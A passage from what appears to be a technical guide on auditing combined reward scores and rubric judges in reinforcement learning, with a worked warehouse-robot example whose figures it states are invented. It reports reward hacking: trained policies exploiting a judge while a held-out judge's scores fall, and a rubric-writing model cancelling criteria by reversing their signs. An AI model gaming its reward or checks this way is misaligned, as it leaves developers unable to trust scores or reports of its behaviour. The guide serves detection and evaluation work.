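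Averaging the few highest scores is another compromise. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, measured how often a monitor scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, scoring only the end of the prompt gave 0.722. Scoring every 256 tokens gave 0.815 using the highest score and 0.828 using the average of the two highest. The difference between these last two results is small. The harmful content was mostly spread throughout the prompts, so the test provides little evidence about short hidden passages.

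The same change made the monitor worse at checking whether an answer agreed with a source document, where its result fell from 0.607 to 0.562. The answer came at the end of the text, so the scores from earlier positions couldn't take it into account. Pooling separate scores works for a violation that is visible within one window, but checking an answer against a document requires the monitor to compare two parts of the text. The braking requirement is similar because it links a car's speed with its later acceleration.

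## Testing a combined score before and after training

A developer can find many faults in a combined score before training, using a few hundred outputs and edited copies of them. Other faults appear only after training, when a policy may have learned to exploit the score. The first three steps below need no training, and the last two apply to a trained system.

| Step | What to choose | Sign of failure |
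|---|---|---|
| 1. Break one requirement at a time in good outputs | how badly to break it | the score drops no more than a paraphrase changes it, or stays above that of an acceptable output |
| 2. Count pairs of logged outputs that break different requirements but score the same | how close two scores must be to count as the same | many ties between violations that need different responses |
| 3. Check which requirements affect the gradient | how many groups of outputs to log | a requirement that the policy often breaks has no effect |
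| 4. Score the trained system on criteria left out of training | which criteria to leave out | the training score rises while the other score falls |
| 5. Count violations of each requirement | the highest acceptable rate | some rate is too high, or the runs are too few to tell |

### Breaking one requirement at a time

A developer can test a combined score by starting with outputs that meet every requirement and making two copies of each, one that breaks a single requirement and one that changes nothing important. For text, the harmless copy is a paraphrase, and for a robot it is a repeat of the same trip. The harmless copies show how much the score moves when nothing important has changed. The broken copies should contain the mildest violation that would make the developer reject the output, because a rule may catch extreme violations and still miss that one.

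*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies this kind of test to the untrained model's answers in 300 clinical cases. The table shows the average change in reward, where the maximum reward is 100.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped word for word | Groups rewritten, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
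| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice changed the reward about as much as a paraphrase did, but in the opposite direction. If the effects add up, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one name would score about 6 points higher. Training on the sum later made answers less appropriate, as these results had suggested it might.

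In a rubric of 20 to 30 equally weighted criteria, each is worth 3 to 5 points, so a loss of only 0.9 points after the deletion suggests that it often left every verdict unchanged. In those cases, either no criterion covered the deleted advice or the judge still gave credit for it. A developer can check the separate verdicts to find out which, then add a criterion or change the judge.

Grouping the criteria word for word removed the reward for naming items but did not increase the penalty for the deletion. A rule can therefore pass a test that uses one edit and fail a test that uses another, so every important requirement needs its own edit.

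The test shows which changes to an answer raise the reward, but not exactly what training will do. Naming an item raised the sum by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, and lowered it by 0.8 in science. Medicine was also where training did the most harm. But adding correct, unrequested material raised the sum in all four subjects, including by 18.9 points in writing, where the model still improved with training.

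Developers can test a single criterion in the same way. For example, the relevance and scope criterion that the researchers added to the clinical rubrics detects padding but not missing advice. The training judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. That share rose to 81.7% when the researchers added terms from the rubric to the answers, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence, about the same as when they paraphrased the answers (56.3%).

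### Comparing rules on the same outputs

A developer who has scored some outputs can see which ones several different rules rank highest. Ren, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) did this in *FACES* for a model that offers emotional support. They scored each answer on five qualities: reading the image, recognising the emotion, understanding the situation, choosing a support strategy, and the final response. They sampled five answers to each of 369 prompts, removed the badly formatted ones, and, for each rule, kept the 457 highest-scoring of the remaining 1,829.

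An answer counted as a critical failure if its score for strategy or for the final response was in the lowest quarter. Of the 457 answers that an equal-weight average ranked highest, 11 (2.4%) were critical failures. The geometric mean, the minimum and a gated rule had none in their top 457. The gated rule averages the first three scores and multiplies the result by the other two.

Eleven answers are not many, and the gated rule had zero failures partly because failure is defined using the same two scores that the rule multiplies. Ren and colleagues also checked the 11 answers with three measures that don't come from the same judge. The answers scored 2.9% to 9.4% lower than the gated rule's selection, a small difference in the expected direction.

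Avoiding the lowest quarter is also a modest standard. The gated rule's selection had an average strategy score of 0.343, or about 2.4 on the judge's scale from 1 to 5. This was the highest average of the four rules, so all of them selected mostly weak strategies.

Gating looked less effective when Ren and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does. A critical failure got the highest advantage in about 55 of the 369 groups (14.9%) with the average and about 41 (11.1%) with gating. In some of these groups every answer may have been poor, and GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring answer in a group even then, whichever scoring rule is used. A developer should therefore check the ranking within groups as well as across the whole log.

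### Counting violations that score the same

Edited outputs contain only the violations that somebody thought of, while a log also shows which ones the policy commits. We can pair logged outputs that break different requirements and count the pairs whose scores differ by less than paraphrasing an output would change its score. The collapse ratio is a similar count for advantages during training.

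Suppose a rule scores an output by counting how many of four pass-or-fail requirements it meets. An output can fail one or more of them in 15 combinations, which form 105 pairs, and in 27 of those pairs both combinations get the same score. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would remove every tie, but the requirement weighted 8 would outweigh the other three together. Having few ties therefore doesn't show that the ranking is right.

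Some ties are harmless, such as one between a missing heading and a missing full stop. But the rule has failed if a missing heading scores the same as a dangerous instruction. The developer should go through the tied pairs and mark those that would lead to different decisions, starting with any in which one output is fit for release and the other isn't.

### Finding requirements that never affect the gradient

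A criterion has no effect on a GRPO update when all answers in the group pass it or all fail it, as the weighted-rubric formula in *CompoWorld* (2026) shows. For each criterion, the developer should count how often all answers pass and how often all fail.

A criterion that every answer passes may need no more training, though the developer should keep checking it. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that when all the answers in a group get the same score on a criterion, it is almost always because they all pass. A criterion that every answer fails is a more serious problem, because training can't improve the model's performance on it until some answers pass. Partial credit, easier prompts or worked examples may help.

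A criterion's score can also vary without affecting the total. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which a model that writes rubrics copied two existing criteria word for word and reversed their signs, so each copy cancelled its original in the sum. The method under test removes criteria whose scores hardly vary. It could miss this fault because the scores of the copies and the originals do vary.

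A more reliable check is to remove all the criteria that concern one requirement, recompute the advantages, and see whether they change. This works for any aggregation rule. For example, if the combined score is the minimum of the individual scores, removing a requirement that never has the lowest score leaves the advantages unchanged.

One response is to give more weight to criteria on which the answers differ. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that directs training towards criteria the current policy can still learn from. *Rubric Dropout* tested this method on medical questions from outside the training data. Late in training, a stronger judge gave the reweighted model 27.0% and a model trained with the original weights 28.2%. The comparison used only one run of each, but it is a reason to find out why a requirement has no effect before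 changing its weight.

### Holding criteria out of training

A policy that has learned to exploit a score will do well on it, so detecting the exploitation requires criteria that were not used in training, and preferably a different judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, two judges graded the same answers to outside medical questions every 20 training steps. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount can't explain this divergence, because its whole curve would be higher but would have the same shape.

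The choice of judge matters because a policy adapts to the judge that trains it. In the clinical study, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that an independent judge failed. This happened on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria before training and on about 45% afterwards. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses three stronger judges and a separate set of test prompts.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks during useful training. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges gave its highest score. With a weak training judge, the training score kept rising well past that point.

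Holding out criteria at random doesn't work well when several of them are nearly the same. If three criteria express one requirement and each has a 20% chance of being held out, all three are held out only 0.8% of the time. If only one or two are held out, training may still reward the behaviour they are supposed to test independently. The developer should hold out all the near-duplicates together.

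But a requirement that is held out completely gets no training. For important requirements, it is better to train on one set of criteria and test on another set written by different people, as the clinical study did with its physicians' criteria. A developer who keeps choosing whichever version scores best on the test criteria is selecting for them, so they become less reliable as a test and will eventually need to be replaced.

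### Reporting each requirement separately

*QUBRIC* (2026) describes a model whose overall score on new questions fell during training, even though its score on reasoning criteria rose by 91 percentage points. The drop came from criteria about what an answer must not do, where its score fell by 30 points because longer answers went beyond the limits the user had set.

A judge's overall preference can hide just as much. In the science part of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the model trained on a weighted sum to the untrained model in 262 of 300 comparisons. But at most 1% of the preferred answers passed the same judge's check for unhelpful or repeated material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers.

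Each requirement needs enough test runs for its separate result to be meaningful. If a system violates a requirement in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 runs, that chance is 4.9%, so a developer who sees no violations can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A single violation would raise this limit to about 1.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

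When a developer tests many requirements, some will show no violations by luck. Suppose a system breaks each of 50 requirements in 1% of runs, independently. The chance that at least one of them shows no violations in 300 runs is about 92%. To keep the overall risk of a wrong claim at 5%, the developer can divide the 5% equally among the requirements, which leaves 0.1% for each.

| Requirements tested | Clean runs needed to show a rate below 1% |
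|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 4 | 437 |
| 50 | 688 |
| 200 | 826 |

The number of runs grows slowly because each run tests all the requirements. However, 300 runs are enough if none of the 50 requirements shows a violation in them, because the share of runs with any violation is then below about 1%, and no single requirement can have a higher rate than that. A developer needs the larger number to be able to certify the clean requirements even if others show violations.

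These figures assume that the test runs resemble real use and that the checks catch every violation. If the judge misses a fifth of violations, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. Repeating one trip 300 times in an empty aisle gives almost no evidence about how the system behaves in a busy aisle.

### A full audit of the warehouse robot

The warehouse manager begins with the four requirements and decides that distance, speed and load are binding on every trip. Lateness is a cost that the manager will accept for a good reason. The engineers then compare the average, the minimum and a two-part rule. If a trip meets all three binding requirements, the two-part rule gives

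(1 + delivery score) / 2

Otherwise, it adds up the negative scores among the three. A trip therefore scores between 0 and 1 if it meets the binding requirements and below 0 if it breaks any of them.

The engineers start with a good trip that scores 0.4 on every requirement and lower one score at a time to −0.2. All the figures in this audit are invented.

| Trip | Average | Minimum | Two-part rule |
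|---|---|---|---|
| Good trip | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Same, but too close to a person | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Same, but too fast | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Same, but load tilted too far | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Same, but late | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Run C (every score 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

In the edit test, repeating the good trip changes its average by about 0.03, while each violation lowers it by 0.15, so violations show up clearly. But the average still ranks the near miss above run C, which broke nothing. The minimum ranks the near miss correctly but treats lateness as equally bad, which contradicts the manager's decision. The two-part rule ranks the near miss correctly and follows the manager's decision on lateness.

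The four trips with one violation form six pairs. All six tie under the average and the minimum, but only the three pairs that involve only binding requirements tie under the two-part rule. The engineers accept these ties in training because fixing either violation raises the reward by the same amount, but they give the operator a separate display for each requirement.

Under the two-part rule, breaking any binding requirement affects the reward, but delivery time can affect how two trips compare only if both meet the binding requirements. If 20% of trips meet them, about half of all groups of eight trips contain at least two that do. If only 2% of trips meet them, about 1% of groups do, and the robot would learn almost nothing about punctuality. The engineers therefore start from a controller that already meets the binding requirements on 20% of its trips.

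The distance score has a weakness because a worker who jumps aside increases the distance. The engineers therefore also record whether anyone had to step out of the robot's way, and they leave this measurement out of training. They now have four binding requirements to test, so they plan 440 trips.

After training, the robot never breaks the distance or speed requirement in the 440 trips, so both rates are below 1%. It tilts the load too far on three trips, or 0.7%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.2%, so the robot hasn't passed the load requirement. Workers step aside on nine trips, so some of the good distance scores were due to the workers moving. The engineers change the distance score to measure how close the robot would have come if the person had stood still. They then retrain the robot and run 440 new trips.

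They keep the two-part rule, although it still loses several kinds of information. A robot that passes people with a margin of 0.01 gets the same reward as one with a margin of 0.4, so training may produce a robot that passes close to the limit. Being 0.2 too close to a person counts the same as being 0.2 over the speed limit. When a trip breaks a binding requirement, the reward no longer shows whether the trip was late.

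Averaging over trips is a more serious problem. Suppose a cautious robot scores 0 on delivery on every trip and gets a reward of 0.5 each time. Another robot cuts corners. On nine trips out of ten, nobody is around the corner, and it scores 0.6 on delivery and gets a reward of 0.8. On the tenth, it passes a worker too closely and gets −0.1. Its average reward is 0.71, so training pushes toward its behavior rather than the cautious robot's.

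A larger penalty would help, but it would have to be about 29 per near miss to outweigh the gain from cutting corners when only one trip in 100 has a near miss. A perfect delivery earns 1, so a penalty that large would make differences in delivery time negligible in any group with a near miss. The engineers leave the penalty as it is and rely on the count of near misses in the 440 trips to detect a robot that cuts corners.
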